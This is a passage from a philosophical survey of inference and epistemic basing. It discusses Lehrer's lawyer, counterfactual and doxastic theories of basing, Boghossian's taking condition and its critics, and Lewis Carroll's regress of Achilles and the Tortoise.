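Jewell argues that a deviant case also meets Wedgwood's condition. A disease destroys Carlos's disposition to reason by modus ponens, though he keeps his other rational habits. Then a lucky brain lesion makes his beliefs follow that pattern again. Jewell holds that the conclusions Carlos now reaches this way are not based on his premises, even though he has a general disposition to believe what his other beliefs make rational. Wedgwood had anticipated such cases and replied that reasoning must exercise a fairly general ability. Jewell answers that Wedgwood states his theory in terms of dispositions,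 and Carlos has the required disposition. The verdict about Carlos is less secure than the one about Ann. If Carlos also gave up his conclusions on finding that a premise was false, it would be natural to say that he had regained his old ability in an unusual way.

Jewell's own solution replaces dispositions with capacities. He holds that to believe for a reason is to exercise a capacity to sustain one belief with another, and that this capacity's function is to make people sensitive to good reasons. A person can exercise the capacity badly, as the juror does when she relies on the coin, whereas a lesion like Margo's bypasses it. *Epistemic Reasons II*, a survey of the field, offers a similar solution based on competence, which it leaves unanalysed. It defends this choice by arguing that competence also helps to explain knowledge, perception and action. But an unanalysed notion of competence,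 like Boghossian's unanalysed notion of rule-following, does not help to decide a disputed case such as Carlos's.

### Lehrer's lawyer

All these repairs add something to the requirement that a ground cause the belief. In 1971 Keith Lehrer argued that the requirement itself is mistaken. In his example, all the evidence indicates that a lawyer's client committed seven murders, and everyone believes that he also committed an eighth. The lawyer, who has absolute faith in the cards, believes that his client is innocent of the eighth murder because the cards indicate it. He then goes back over the evidence and finds a complicated line of reasoning that proves it.

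The lawyer sees that the reasoning is correct. But the murders are so horrible that he, like everyone else, badly wants to believe that the killer of all eight victims has been found. Without his faith in the cards, this desire would make him doubt his client's innocence despite the reasoning. Lehrer concludes that the reasoning gives the lawyer knowledge, although it does not explain why he holds the belief. If knowledge requires basing a belief on a good reason, then the lawyer's belief is based on the evidence, and so a belief can be based on evidence that does not cause it.

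*Epistemic Reasons II* points out that the lawyer example counts against causal theories only if the evidence does nothing to sustain the belief. What the lawyer would believe without the cards doesn't show this. Jewell compares two people holding up a piano. Johanna is strong enough to hold it alone, and Margot helps only while Johanna is holding it. The piano would fall if Johanna let go but not if Margot did, yet both are holding it up. Likewise, the evidence might help sustain the lawyer's belief even though it could not do so without the cards.

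Suppose the evidence has no effect on the lawyer's belief. Alvin Goldman thought that the lawyer then neither knows that his client is innocent nor is justified in believing it. Korcz (1997) reports in *Recent Work On The Basing Relation* that Robert Audi argued for the same conclusion. If the cards had indicated guilt, the lawyer would have believed his client guilty. Since they indicated innocence, he would have believed his client innocent even if that had been false. If someone's evidence justifies his belief, it should not be a matter of luck that he avoided believing a falsehood.

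Korcz replies that this objection depends on the cards being unreliable. If they were reliable and the lawyer knew it, the reasoning could still add to his justification. His sincere recognition that the reasoning supports his belief would then indicate that he bases the belief on it.

Bondy and Carter also side with Lehrer about basing, though not about knowledge. They hold that the lawyer infers his client's innocence from the evidence, and that inferring a conclusion from premises one believes is enough for basing it on them. They count this as an inference because he regards his belief in the evidence as a good reason for his belief in the conclusion, although philosophers dispute whether that is what makes a step an inference. They think his belief is justified, but he may not know that his client is innocent, because he could easily have drawn a different card.

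Bondy and Carter also offer a simpler case, in which brain scientists have prevented evidence about a client's guilt or innocence from affecting her lawyer's belief about it. The lawyer reasons carefully, recognizes that the evidence is good, and would let it affect her belief if she could. They challenge causal theorists to explain why the lack of a causal effect should matter when the inference is otherwise normal.

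A causal theorist can answer by separating two beliefs. Lehrer's lawyer believes that the evidence proves his client innocent, and this belief rests on his study of the evidence. His belief that his client is innocent came earlier, and it would survive the discovery that the evidence was forged as long as he kept his faith in the cards. He is like the loyal friend who could cite the alibi in this respect. If she regards her belief in the alibi as a good reason for her belief in her friend's innocence, Bondy and Carter have to say that she bases her belief in his innocence on the alibi, which is hard to accept. But the causal theorist's answer relies on the judgement that she doesn't, and Bondy and Carter could reject it. Turri thinks the lawyer clearly doesn't know that his client is innocent, but admits that he has found no plausible argument for this that doesn't beg the question.

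### Counterfactual and doxastic theories

Marshall Swain wanted to agree with Lehrer about the lawyer while keeping as much of the causal theory as he could. On his counterfactual theory, a reason that did not cause a belief can still be its ground if it would have caused the belief had the actual cause been absent and the person still had both the reason and the belief. In the lawyer's case, this means taking away the cards but leaving him with the reasoning and the belief that his client is innocent. He must then also lack the desire to see one killer blamed for everything, since it would have prevented the belief. Without that desire, the reasoning would cause the belief.

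The standard counterexample comes from Joseph Tolliver. A physics student measures the length of a pendulum and calculates its period, the time it takes to complete a swing. She knows how to calculate the length from the period too, but she bases her belief about the period on her belief about the length, not the other way round. Suppose she had still held both beliefs, but the measurement had not caused her belief about the length. According to Tolliver, her belief about the period would then have caused her belief about the length, so Swain's theory wrongly implies that each belief is based on the other. A defender could reply that the student would first have to make a new inference, which is too large a change to allow when asking what would have happened.

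Turri's more basic objection is that a reason makes no difference to a belief if it would have caused the belief but didn't. Such a reason is like a pitcher who sits in the clubhouse while his team wins. He might have won the game if the starter had been unable to play, but he made no difference to this victory.

Doxastic theories, named after the Greek word for belief, make basing depend on what the person thinks of the reason. On the simplest version, a belief is based on a reason if the person believes that it is a good reason for that belief. The dog case fits this well, since So-Hyun does not think Adede's word is worth anything. The standard counterexample, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is Ezekiel, who belongs to a cult and believes whatever its leader tells him. One day the leader tells him that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes. Ezekiel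 accepts this, but that does not make his belief in God the basis for all his other beliefs, including ones about the weather.

In a more ordinary case from Turri, Martin thinks that there is water under the surface of Mars and that the conditions for life are abundant throughout the universe, and he judges each of these to be good evidence of life elsewhere. But months on the academic job market have exhausted him, and he neglects his judgement about Mars. He bases his belief in life elsewhere only on the abundance of suitable conditions. This may be irrational, but it seems possible, and the simple doxastic theory implies that it is impossible. Critics also point out that young children seem to believe things for reasons before they have any idea of what a good reason is.

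The causal and doxastic theories fail in different cases, which is a reason to combine them. In *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*, Ru Ye proposes that a belief is based on a reason when the reason causes the belief, and does so because the person believes that the reason supports it. This excludes the stumble even if Jewell believes that thunder is evidence of lightning, because that belief plays no part in his tripping. It also excludes Ezekiel's and Martin's idle judgements.

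Jewell had already described a case that threatens theories of this kind. John has a brain lesion. Whenever he believes that someone is rude and that her rudeness makes it likely that she is his friend, the lesion makes these two beliefs cause him to believe that she is his friend. He does not reason from them. His belief that rudeness supports the conclusion helps cause him to accept it, but through a lesion, so the problem of deviance returns. *What the tortoise should do* (2024) describes the general dilemma. If basing is a neutral process, it does not seem to be something people do in response to the content of their reasons. If it requires a further principle linking reason and belief, the account makes believing for a reason too intellectual.

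### Neta's argument and proposal

Neta approaches the dilemma by asking how a person can lose the justification for a belief. So-Hyun might get evidence that the dog belongs to another breed, which would count directly against her belief. She might get evidence that she remembers breeds badly, which would count against her ground. Or she might get evidence that casts doubt only on whether her ground supports her belief. For example, an eminent statistician who can read her mind might assure her that her evidence, taken as a whole, does not support her belief. Neta calls this "side defeat". Adding premises to her ground would not prevent it, because the statistician could say the same about the larger set. Neta thinks a theory of basing should explain why side defeat is possible.

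Representationalists explain side defeat by saying that basing involves believing that the reason supports the conclusion, and that side defeat takes away the justification for this further belief. In reply, Neta imagines a bizarre but possible discovery by psychologists: people who judge correctly that a certain reason supports a certain belief usually have a very local disorder that prevents that belief from responding to that reason. So-Hyun hears about this. She has no new reason to doubt that her recollection supports her belief, but she now has good reason to think that her belief doesn't respond to it. According to Neta, this is side defeat, even though nothing threatens her belief about support.

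Dispositionalists say instead that basing is the exercise of a disposition to form the belief in response to the reason, and that side defeat is getting a reason to distrust this disposition. So-Hyun's case can also illustrate Neta's reply. Her belief comes from her recollection, but she has excellent, misleading evidence that it comes from a label on the dog's collar. She then learns that what she recalls doesn't indicate the breed. This gives her a reason to distrust the disposition she actually exercised. But as far as she can reasonably tell, that disposition has nothing to do with her belief. Neta therefore says that she has no reason to give up the belief and that no side defeat occurs.

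In replying to dispositionalists, Neta assumes that the news can undermine So-Hyun's belief only if she can reasonably see it as relevant. That assumption is open to question. Her belief rests on something she now has reason to think worthless, and some philosophers will say that it is unjustified whether or not she can tell.

Neta argues that requiring both a belief about support and a disposition doesn't help, because the psychologists' discovery would still cause side defeat. The two have to be connected. He proposes that the person points in thought to the explanatory link between her reason and her belief, and classifies that link as what justifies the belief. Her reason explains her belief in virtue of her doing this. Neta (2019), in *The Basing Relation*, presents the same idea in terms of a disposition. The person represents the exercise of this disposition as her own and as justifying,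 and representing it this way makes it the particular exercise it is.

The words "in virtue of" are meant to exclude deviant chains. Neta adapts an example of Davidson's, in which a climber wants to let go of a rope that holds his companion, and this desire makes him so nervous that he trembles and lets go. Suppose the desire also makes him point in thought to the link between his wanting to let go and his letting go, and classify that link as justifying. The desire is still not the reason for which he let go, because his thought did not create the link. Neta holds that in genuine basing the thought does create the link, and he calls this conjuring. Someone who says "I hereby pronounce you husband and wife" likewise creates the marriage that the words describe.

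This rules out the stumble, because the stumble would have led Jewell to see the lightning regardless of what he thought about the link. But law and custom give the words of a wedding their power, and it is much less clear what would give a thought the power to determine what explains a belief.

Neta's claims about mistaken reasons are also in tension. Korcz describes Wiley, who has so many mental pictures of roadrunners that when a blur crosses the desert road, he thinks he saw the bird clearly. Wiley cites the clear image as his reason for believing he saw a roadrunner, but the belief actually rests on the blur and on what he has learned about roadrunners. Neta allows that people can misidentify their reasons in this way. But his objection to dispositionalists relied on someone who was justified in being wrong about her grounds, and his own theory avoids the objection only if nobody can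 be justified in such a mistake. Neta says people have privileged access to their own acts of pointing, so false beliefs about them can't be fully justified. This doesn't obviously cover Wiley, who knows that he is treating something as his reason but is wrong about what it is.

### Cause, cause through content, and ground

None of these theories is free of serious objections, but the cases make it possible to distinguish three relations between a step and a conclusion:

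- A step causes a conclusion when the person has the conclusion at least partly because of the step. Margo's belief about her coffee causes her belief about Gallo, but only because of where her lesion happens to be.
- A step causes a conclusion through its content when it has this effect because of what it is about. The depressive's thought about his own fun brings on his thought about suffering in this way. So does the belief about thunder in the case of the stumble, since it is thunder that makes Jewell nervous.
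- A step is a ground of a conclusion when the person holds the conclusion in the light of it. So-Hyun's recollection is her ground for believing that the dog is a Chinese Crested. Audi describes beliefs held for reasons as responses to those reasons, and not mere effects of them.

Causal theories hold that every ground is also a cause, which Lehrer, Bondy and Carter would deny. If a person would lose some justification for the conclusion by losing her justification for a step, that is a good sign that the step is a ground. Jewell would lose some in this way in the ordinary thunder case if she heard about the lorry. Neta considers defining grounds this way but rejects the definition because he thinks it reverses the order of explanation. On his view, the person loses justification for the conclusion because the step was her ground.

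These relations call for different evidence. If the answer changes when someone alters the steps that a language model displays, that is evidence that the steps cause the answer. If the answer stays the same when the steps are reworded but changes when their meaning changes, that is evidence that they cause it through their content. The depressive's thought about his own fun could pass both tests, but it is not his ground for believing that there is suffering in the world.

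## Must a reasoner take the premises to support the conclusion?

Boghossian's explanation is that the depressive infers nothing because he does not take his having fun to support the claim that there is suffering in the world. Boghossian holds that inferring "necessarily involves the thinker taking his premises to support his conclusion", and that the thinker must draw the conclusion because he takes them to support it. He calls this the taking condition.

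Boghossian found the idea that a reasoner must take the premises to support the conclusion in the work of the German logician Gottlob Frege, who described inferring as judging something "because we are cognisant of other truths" that justify it. This wording wrongly excludes inferences from false beliefs, such as the inference that platypuses are not mammals. It also excludes inferences whose premises fail to justify the conclusion, because people can be cognisant only of what is the case. Boghossian therefore asks only that the thinker judge the premises true and take them, rightly or wrongly, to support the conclusion. The gambler who expects tails after five heads meets this condition. He has made an inference, though it involves what Gottlieb and colleagues call "bad taking".

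The taking condition would be trivial if "taking" just meant inferring. In *Against the Taking Condition*, McHugh and Way (2016) understand taking as representing the premises as supporting the conclusion, which they distinguish from merely treating the premises as supporting it. Someone who strolls onto a frozen lake treats the ice as thick enough, since her behaviour would make sense only if it were, but she may have no thought about the ice at all. McHugh and Way agree that anyone who infers treats her premises as supporting her conclusion. They deny that she must also represent them as supporting it, or that such a representation must be part of why she draws the conclusion. Philosophers also disagree about whether the representation would be a belief, an intuition or something else.

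### Causation and responsibility

The example of the depressive is weaker evidence for the taking condition than it first appears. Boghossian concedes that the taking must cause the conclusion in the right way, so deviant causal chains remain a problem. Smithies builds an example on this concession in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*. Suppose the depressive thinks, absurdly, that his having fun supports the claim that the world is full of suffering, and this thought makes him believe, by mere association, that he is the King of Spain. He has not inferred that he is the King of Spain. So he would not be inferring either if the same kind of association produced the belief that the world is full of suffering, even though he would then be taking his premise to support his conclusion.

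Boghossian can accept this, because he offers the taking condition only as necessary for inference. But whatever excludes the deviant cases may also exclude the ordinary depressive. McHugh and Way point out that several theories already exclude him without appealing to taking, for instance because he isn't following a rule or aiming to get things right.

Boghossian (2018) gives a better argument, from responsibility, in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*. He says that, for the purposes of the theory of knowledge, inference must make the premises the thinker's basis for the conclusion, let others assess that basis as good or bad, and make the thinker responsible for having reasoned well or badly. Digestion also goes well or badly, but people are at most indirectly responsible for it, because they do not control it. So inferring must be something people do. Boghossian thinks that doing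 something requires an aim and a view about how to achieve it. A reasoner aims to work out what she has reason to believe, and she gets her view about how to do that by taking the premises to support the conclusion.

Mark Richard proposed a less demanding account of responsibility. In his example, someone changes a light bulb, the light won't go on, and she finds herself thinking that she probably pulled a wire out of the fixture. She did not carry out the process that led to this thought, but it is up to her whether to keep the belief, so she is responsible for it. Boghossian replies that this makes her responsible for the belief but not for the reasoning. Besides, to decide whether to keep the belief, she must ask whether it follows, and that is explicit reasoning of the kind Richard's example leaves out.

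Smithies's stronger objection is that the argument from responsibility proves too much. People also hold one another responsible for beliefs that involve no inference, as when someone refuses to believe what is in plain view. If responsibility required action, and action required a view about what supports what, then believing what one sees would require such a view too. Boghossian says it doesn't, because a perceptual appearance already has the content of the belief it justifies, whereas the premises of an inference do not. That difference is real, but it concerns how beliefs are justified and doesn't explain why people are answerable for both kinds of belief when only one involves taking.

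Valaris (2020), in *Reasoning, Defeasibility, and the Taking Condition*, gives a different argument for the condition, based on how easily new information can undermine an inference. In his example, Jacinta hears the doorbell and infers that Amit is home. Her inference may depend on knowing that he went out without his keys, and indefinitely many further facts could undermine it, just as learning that Tweety is an emu undermines the inference from "Tweety is a bird" to "Tweety can fly". She isn't following the rule "whenever the doorbell rings, believe that Amit is home", which would be irrational. Valaris argues that no list of rules is likely to capture this sensitivity to further facts. He thinks that working out what a situation supports is an achievement in its own right, which a person can get right or wrong, and that it therefore involves a state much like a belief.

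On this account, taking does something that simple rules don't seem able to do. But a good driver adjusts to rain, gravel and tired passengers without following a list of rules, and it isn't obvious that she needs a belief about what each situation calls for. The taking condition still has defenders, including Peacocke (2026), who endorses it in *Deductive Inference and Mental Agency* for deductive reasoning, where the premises are meant to guarantee the conclusion.

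### Hlobil's observation

Suppose someone concludes that she will pass a test because her horoscope promised great things, while judging that her horoscope has no bearing on whether she will pass. Hlobil claims in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference* that it is either impossible or seriously irrational to infer something while judging the inference to be bad. He calls this the Inferential Moorean Phenomenon, after the philosopher G. E. Moore, who noticed that it is odd to assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is".

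The claim needs two qualifications. First, it concerns a particular step, so someone who has worked through a very long proof can sensibly think she has probably made a mistake somewhere, provided she can't say where. Second, a bad inference is one that the relevant standard doesn't permit. A scientist may admit that her evidence doesn't guarantee her conclusion, because she only meant it to make the conclusion likely.

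Hlobil is puzzled by how the conflict arises. Two judgments can contradict each other because each has a content. An inference seems to be something a person does, with no content beyond that of its premises and conclusion, so it is unclear what the judgment "that was a bad inference" conflicts with. If every inference included a taking, the judgment would simply conflict with that taking. Hlobil suspects that this is why the taking condition seems so plausible, since anyone who tries to imagine a person inferring without taking the premises to support the conclusion ends up imagining someone like the horoscope reader.

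Hlobil would rather ask whether a theory of inference explains the phenomenon than start from the taking condition, since philosophers can each give "taking" a different meaning. He finds that three leading theories don't explain it. Broome says that the reasoner's step seems right to her, but people can rationally reject what seems right, as they do when they know that the Müller-Lyer lines are equal even though they look unequal. Boghossian relies on an unanalysed notion of following a rule, which doesn't explain why it is irrational to follow a rule one thinks incorrect. Hlobil offers no explanation of his own.

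McHugh and Way reply that claims weaker than the taking condition fit the phenomenon equally well. They distinguish three:

- Whoever infers takes the premises to support the conclusion, but perhaps only as a result of inferring (the consequence condition).
- Whoever infers is committed to the premises' supporting the conclusion, whether or not she has any view about it (the commitment condition).
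- Nobody infers a conclusion while taking the premises not to support it (the negative condition).

If the horoscope reader's state of mind is impossible, the negative condition is enough to exclude it. If it is merely irrational, McHugh and Way say that she is going badly wrong by her own judgment, and that this is irrational whether or not she also has contradictory beliefs. They accept a version of the commitment condition, on which it is irrational to infer a conclusion while denying that the premises support it or suspending judgment about whether they do.

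Their most effective point is a comparison with belief. It would be just as odd to believe something while believing that there is no reason to believe it. But the explanation can't be that every belief comes with a further belief that there is a reason for it, since that further belief would need another, and so on without end. The oddness must have some other explanation, which may well cover the horoscope reader too. Hlobil could fairly answer that "going wrong by her own lights" describes the conflict without explaining how an inference can give rise to it. Even so, the comparison leaves much less reason to explain the conflict by a hidden representation.

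### Acting for reasons without judging them

Wright (2013), in *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"*, would drop the condition that a reasoner must take the premises to support the conclusion. His main reason is that it leads to a regress, since a thinker seems to need a further inference to get from the taking to the conclusion. He argues that any way of stopping the regress must allow that some movements of thought are in good order without the thinker taking them to be, and that some inferences could then be of this kind. He instead offers the Simple Proposal, on which someone infers a conclusion from premises when she accepts the premises and comes to accept the conclusion for the reason that she accepts them.

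Wright models this on ordinary action. A woman who wants a beer and believes there is a six-pack in the fridge heads for the kitchen. Her desire and belief explain why she goes and make going rational. She doesn't also need to think that they give her a good reason to go. People generally do what they believe will satisfy their desires, unless something overrides this, without consulting a rule to that effect. If someone was free to act on her supposed beliefs and desires but consistently didn't, there would be no basis for saying she had them. Wright suggests that basic rules of inference govern thought in the same way.

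The comparison works less well for bad inferences, as Wright admits. Some people reason from "if it's a dog, it's an animal" and "it isn't a dog" to "it isn't an animal". Nobody has to reason like that to count as having beliefs, so something else must make this pattern an inference. Wright says an account of acting for a reason would settle the matter, but he doesn't have one.

Smithies mainly objects that the condition cannot account for much of what people know by inference. Suppose someone knows that rain is forecast for tomorrow and that her friend will cancel their bike ride if it rains. She may think both things through and conclude that the ride is off without considering whether her premises support that conclusion. She may think only of the forecast, while what she knows about her friend stays in the background. Or she may go to bed wondering whether the ride will happen and wake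 up knowing that it is off. Boghossian might say that the sleeper has only a reliable belief, or that what she knows has caused an intuition. The first answer denies people knowledge they ordinarily credit themselves with. Smithies objects to the second that her conclusion counts as knowledge only if her background beliefs do, and mere causation wouldn't explain that. He seems right that she knows the ride is off, but Boghossian could still doubt that she did anything in her sleep that she is responsible for.

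Boghossian uses the example of a tennis player to show how a taking might guide someone without a further inference. The player intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to his left and a forehand if it comes to his right, and when the ball comes he acts on this intention. Smithies thinks the example counts against Boghossian, because the player also believes that the ball is coming to his left, and this belief combines with his conditional intention to produce the intention to hit a backhand now. This transition has the form of an inference, involves the player's own attitudes, and explains why his shot was rational, even though he had no time to go through the premises consciously. Boghossian could deny that this is an inference because the player does not take the premises to support the conclusion, but without independent support that reply would assume the condition it is meant to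 defend.

### Reasons the reasoner cannot identify

Boghossian says that a reasoner is aware, or can become aware, of why she moves from some beliefs to others. In *Inference without Reckoning*, Siegel argues against this with the example of someone who usually eats three slices of pepperoni pizza. Tonight she wants no more after one slice, and she concludes that the pizza is yucky. Without knowing it, she is responding to the pepperoni's very salty taste, its greasy look, its association with someone she dislikes who loves it, and moral arguments against eating meat that have begun to affect her. If the next bites were less salty, or if she learned that the person she dislikes no longer liked pepperoni, her conclusion would weaken.

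Siegel counts this as an inference because the diner's conclusion is better or worse depending on what it rests on. The moral arguments may be a respectable ground for avoiding the pizza, whereas the enemy's tastes are a poor one. The diner might still take these things to support her conclusion by thinking that something or other about the pizza makes it yucky. But the salt, the grease and the rest produce both this vague thought and her conclusion, so the thought doesn't explain why she reaches the conclusion. Alternatively, she might represent each of the four things as a reason without being able to discover that she does. This would technically satisfy the taking condition, but Siegel finds it hard to say what such a representation adds to her response to those things. It also wouldn't help her answer for her conclusion, which is what Boghossian wanted takings to do.

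A sceptic may suspect that the diner's dislike of her enemy has spread to the food merely by association. Siegel's description counts against this, since news about the enemy would weaken the diner's conclusion, and on the usual view associations don't respond to information. But Siegel stipulates that the news would have this effect, and a real diner's disgust might well survive it.

### Children, infants and a crow

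Boghossian knows that people often infer things with no conscious thought about support. He arranges human inferences in a series, numbered by how explicit they are:

- In inference 2.0, the thinker asks what follows from something she believes, judges that a certain conclusion does, knows the principle behind the step, and draws the conclusion for that reason. People do this when they work out a proof. Boghossian also gives the example of people who asked, before the 2016 presidential election, whether the evidence really showed that Donald Trump was unlikely to win.
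- Inference 1.75 is the same, except that the thinker does not know which principle makes the step a good one.
- Inference 1.5 is quick and effortless, like the rain inference. The thinker is aware of the premises and the conclusion but does not seem to ask what follows or to judge that anything does.
- Inference 1.25 belongs to children. A boy playing hide-and-seek sees his friend's bicycle against a tree and concludes that she is behind some other tree, since she would not have left it where she was hiding. He may not even be able to think about what supports what.

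All four count as inference for Boghossian, so he has to find a taking in the last two, which he says is tacit. Someone who has just bought a phone follows the instructions for unlocking it step by step. Later she unlocks it with her mind on other things, but the instructions still guide her, and she tries to recall them when something goes wrong. He conjectures that children understand "follows from" once they can distinguish appearance from reality, at about three or four. Smithies replies that toddlers who can barely speak say "Dada!" when they hear the front door, and seem to know by inference who is there.

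The difficulty is greater with younger subjects. Levy's *Who is a Reasoner?* cites a 2002 experiment by Gergely and colleagues in which 14-month-old infants saw an adult switch on a light by touching it with her head. The infants tended to use their heads too if the adult's hands had been free, but not if her hands had been occupied. It is natural to think that the infants in the first case inferred that the light needs a head, because the adult's hands were free and she would have used them if she could. But infants of that age probably lack some of the concepts in this inference, and they are unlikely to have gone through every step consciously.

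Levy's other hard case is Betty, a New Caledonian crow. Food lay in a small basket at the bottom of a vertical tube, and on earlier trials Betty had lifted the basket out with a hooked wire. This time she had only a straight wire. She tried it, and when that didn't work, she took it to a crack in a plastic tray, bent it into a hook, and fetched the food. People disagree about whether this was reasoning or the result of conditioning. Levy leaves the question open but objects to settling it by definition.

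Boghossian confines his subject to conscious, voluntary, person-level reasoning. He excludes animals because they could not have chosen to think otherwise, and machines because people hold their designers, builders or users responsible instead. Levy answers that philosophers can't choose the boundaries of reasoning if they want to know what it is. Psychologists already use the notion to explain behaviour, and apply it well beyond conscious thought. Boghossian could say that conscious reasoning is a genuine kind within this larger one. Levy allows for that, but thinks a theory covering both would explain more.

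On Levy's own view, a reasoner is someone whose behaviour others can represent as if she were going through a fully conscious and explicit process. He compares this with decision theory, in which a person with consistent preferences behaves as if she were maximizing her expected utility, even if she never calculates anything. Such a description can be useful without matching what happens inside the thing it describes. Levy imagines tractors that climb better in reverse, and village children who explain this by saying that the tractors are afraid of steep slopes and prefer not to see them. The tractors do not count as reasoners, however, because Levy also requires a real mental process in which the subject responds inferentially to her premises. He suggests that a response is inferential when it aims at settling a question. The requirement of an inferential response separates reasoning from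 association, but Levy only sketches it.

Those who keep the taking condition can therefore credit the infants with tacit takings or deny that they infer. On the first option, a 14-month-old's taking could not involve the concept of support, and it is hard to see how it would then differ from merely treating one thing as a reason for another. On the second, they need another account of what the infants do. Boghossian is willing to describe what animals do as transitions that depend on the content of their mental states, but this description also fits the depressive's association. He would need a further distinction to separate Betty from the depressive, and that distinction might also separate human inference from association.

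Those who give up the condition must accept that infants and perhaps crows make inferences for which nobody would hold them responsible. Smithies accepts this because he thinks responsibility requires the ability to reflect on one's reasons, and a creature can have reasons and respond to them without that ability. It is harder for this side to say what an inferential response is. Wright leaves acting for a reason unanalysed, Siegel sets out to illuminate inference without defining it, and Smithies doubts that anyone can explain it in more basic terms. Levy's suggestion at least gives an observer something to look for. The crow Betty bent the wire only after the straight one had failed, as she might if she were trying to settle how to reach the food. But her earlier success with hooks might have produced the same behaviour by conditioning.

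## Lewis Carroll's regress and what a taking could be

Wright's main reason for dropping the taking condition is a regress that Lewis Carroll set out in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a comic dialogue published in *Mind* in 1895. Abeles and Moktefi (2017) report that it drew no response in Carroll's lifetime, although logicians had replied at once to a logical puzzle he published a year earlier. Philosophers now regard the dialogue as a classic.

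### Achilles and the Tortoise

Achilles has caught up with the Tortoise and is sitting on its back. The Tortoise asks him to write down two premises and a conclusion from the first proposition in Euclid's geometry:

- (A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) These two sides of the triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) So these two sides are equal to each other.

Achilles and the Tortoise agree that Z follows from A and B. They also agree that a reader might accept A and B without accepting that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise asks Achilles to treat him as that reader and to force him, by logic, to accept Z.

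Achilles asks him to accept what is missing:

- (C) If A and B are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise agrees as soon as Achilles has put C in his notebook, and Achilles then expects him to accept Z. But someone could accept A, B and C, the Tortoise points out, and still fail to see a further truth:

- (D) If A, B and C are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise grants D too but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles protests that Logic would now take the Tortoise by the throat and tell him he has no choice. The Tortoise answers that anything Logic tells him is worth writing down, so Achilles adds E, which says that if A, B, C and D are true, Z must be true. When the narrator comes back some months later, the notebook is nearly full. The Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps and expects several million more.

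Achilles didn't need C, because if A and B entail Z, they do so whether or not the Tortoise accepts C. If they don't entail Z, then C is false and the Tortoise shouldn't accept it. Logicians therefore distinguish premises from rules of inference, which permit the step from premises to conclusion but aren't themselves among the premises. On this diagnosis, Achilles went wrong by writing down as a premise something he should have used as a rule.

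### The same regress in a mind

The diagnosis explains what an argument needs in order to be valid. The taking condition concerns what a person needs in order to infer, and there the Tortoise's procedure is harder to stop. The man in the rain case has two premises, that it rained last night and that if it rained, the streets are wet. Suppose that his taking is this belief:

- (T1) My two premises support the conclusion that the streets are wet.

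If T1 works as another premise, he is now inferring from three beliefs. He must then take all three to support the conclusion, which requires another belief:

- (T2) My two premises and T1 together support the conclusion that the streets are wet.

If T2 is a premise too, he needs a T3, and so on. Boghossian requires him to draw the conclusion because of his taking, so he would need all of these beliefs first and would never choose his shoes. Blake-Turner, who restates the regress this way, concludes that takings cannot always be premises. Anyone who believes in takings has to give them some other role.

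Calling T1 a rule doesn't explain how it enters the man's thinking, because a rule of logic is as abstract as an argument. Suppose he has in mind the rule that from P, and if P then Q, one may derive Q. To use it, he has to recognize that his two beliefs fit the pattern and that the rule therefore lets him conclude that the streets are wet. That looks like a further inference, from a general rule and a fact about the case. Suppose instead that the rule operates in him without his having it in mind, as the built-in rules of Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum do. Then no regress starts, but nothing here amounts to his taking the premises to support the conclusion, and even the logician who rejects modus ponens has the rule in this sense.

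Boghossian answers that takings guide the thinker as rules do, and that this kind of guidance can't be analyzed further. Blake-Turner objects that Boghossian doesn't explain where takings come from. If a thinker reached each taking by inference, that inference would need another taking, and a second regress would begin even if no taking ever served as a premise. A satisfactory account therefore has to explain both what a taking does and how it arises.

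### Two tests

Some states could avoid both regresses without being takings. *Inferring by Attaching Force* (Hlobil 2019) proposes two tests for whether a state is of the right kind.

The commitment test requires that a taking always commit the reasoner to the goodness of her inference. It is based on Hlobil's observation that someone like the horoscope reader would be irrational to infer something while judging the inference bad. He adds that she would also be irrational to infer it while thinking that, for all she knows, the inference is bad, and that she would feel the conflict if she had both the inference and the doubt in mind. A taking must conflict with such thoughts. The inference itself need not be good, and the gambler who expects tails, for example, is committed to the goodness of a bad one.

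According to the testimony test, nobody can acquire a taking just by accepting someone else's word. In Hlobil's example, G. H. Hardy visits Srinivasa Ramanujan in hospital and says that his taxi's number, 1729, seemed dull. Ramanujan replies that it is the smallest number that is the sum of two positive cubes in two different ways (1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³). Hlobil supposes that Ramanujan inferred this from the taxi's number in a single step. If Ramanujan then told Hardy that the premise supports the conclusion, Hardy could believe him and reach the same conclusion, but only by using this testimony as an extra premise, so he would not have made Ramanujan's inference.

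An opponent could reply that Hardy already has the taking and lacks only some disposition or causal link. Hlobil asks us to imagine neuroscientists who supply whatever is missing at the moment Hardy accepts the testimony. He finds it incredible that Hardy could then make Ramanujan's inference without having thought about it for himself. His judgment rests on a far-fetched case, and some readers may feel that the neuroscientists have given Hardy some of Ramanujan's talent.

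### Beliefs and seemings

A belief that the premises support the conclusion passes the commitment test, because it contradicts the judgement that they don't. It would also explain why people can often defend their inferences when challenged. But such a belief fails the testimony test, because people often acquire beliefs by testimony. It is also the kind of state that tends to turn into another premise.

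Making the belief tacit might prevent this. In *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, Shea reads Boghossian's tacit takings as beliefs that the thinker can state if asked. Shea doubts that ordinary people could state them. Someone who reasons well with "if" and "and" may have no idea how to justify the steps without having taken a philosophy class. A tacit belief also doesn't explain why the conclusion feels as though it follows when the thinker infers it.

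An intuition explains this feeling better. Philosophers use "intuition" or "seeming" for the state of something striking a person as true, whether or not she believes it. A person can't acquire an intuition just by being willing to take someone's word, so intuitions pass the testimony test, which beliefs fail. According to Hlobil, intuitions fail the commitment test because people can rationally reject what seems true to them, the same reason he gave earlier against Broome.

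Chudnoff, in *Inferential Seemings*, tries to get more out of intuition. He begins with an experience familiar from mathematics lessons. How many ways are there to choose 3 numbers from 10? There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered lists of three, and each set of three appears in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 of them, so there are 720 ÷ 6 = 120 sets. A textbook then gives the general formula for choosing r things from n:

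> n! / ((n − r)! r!)

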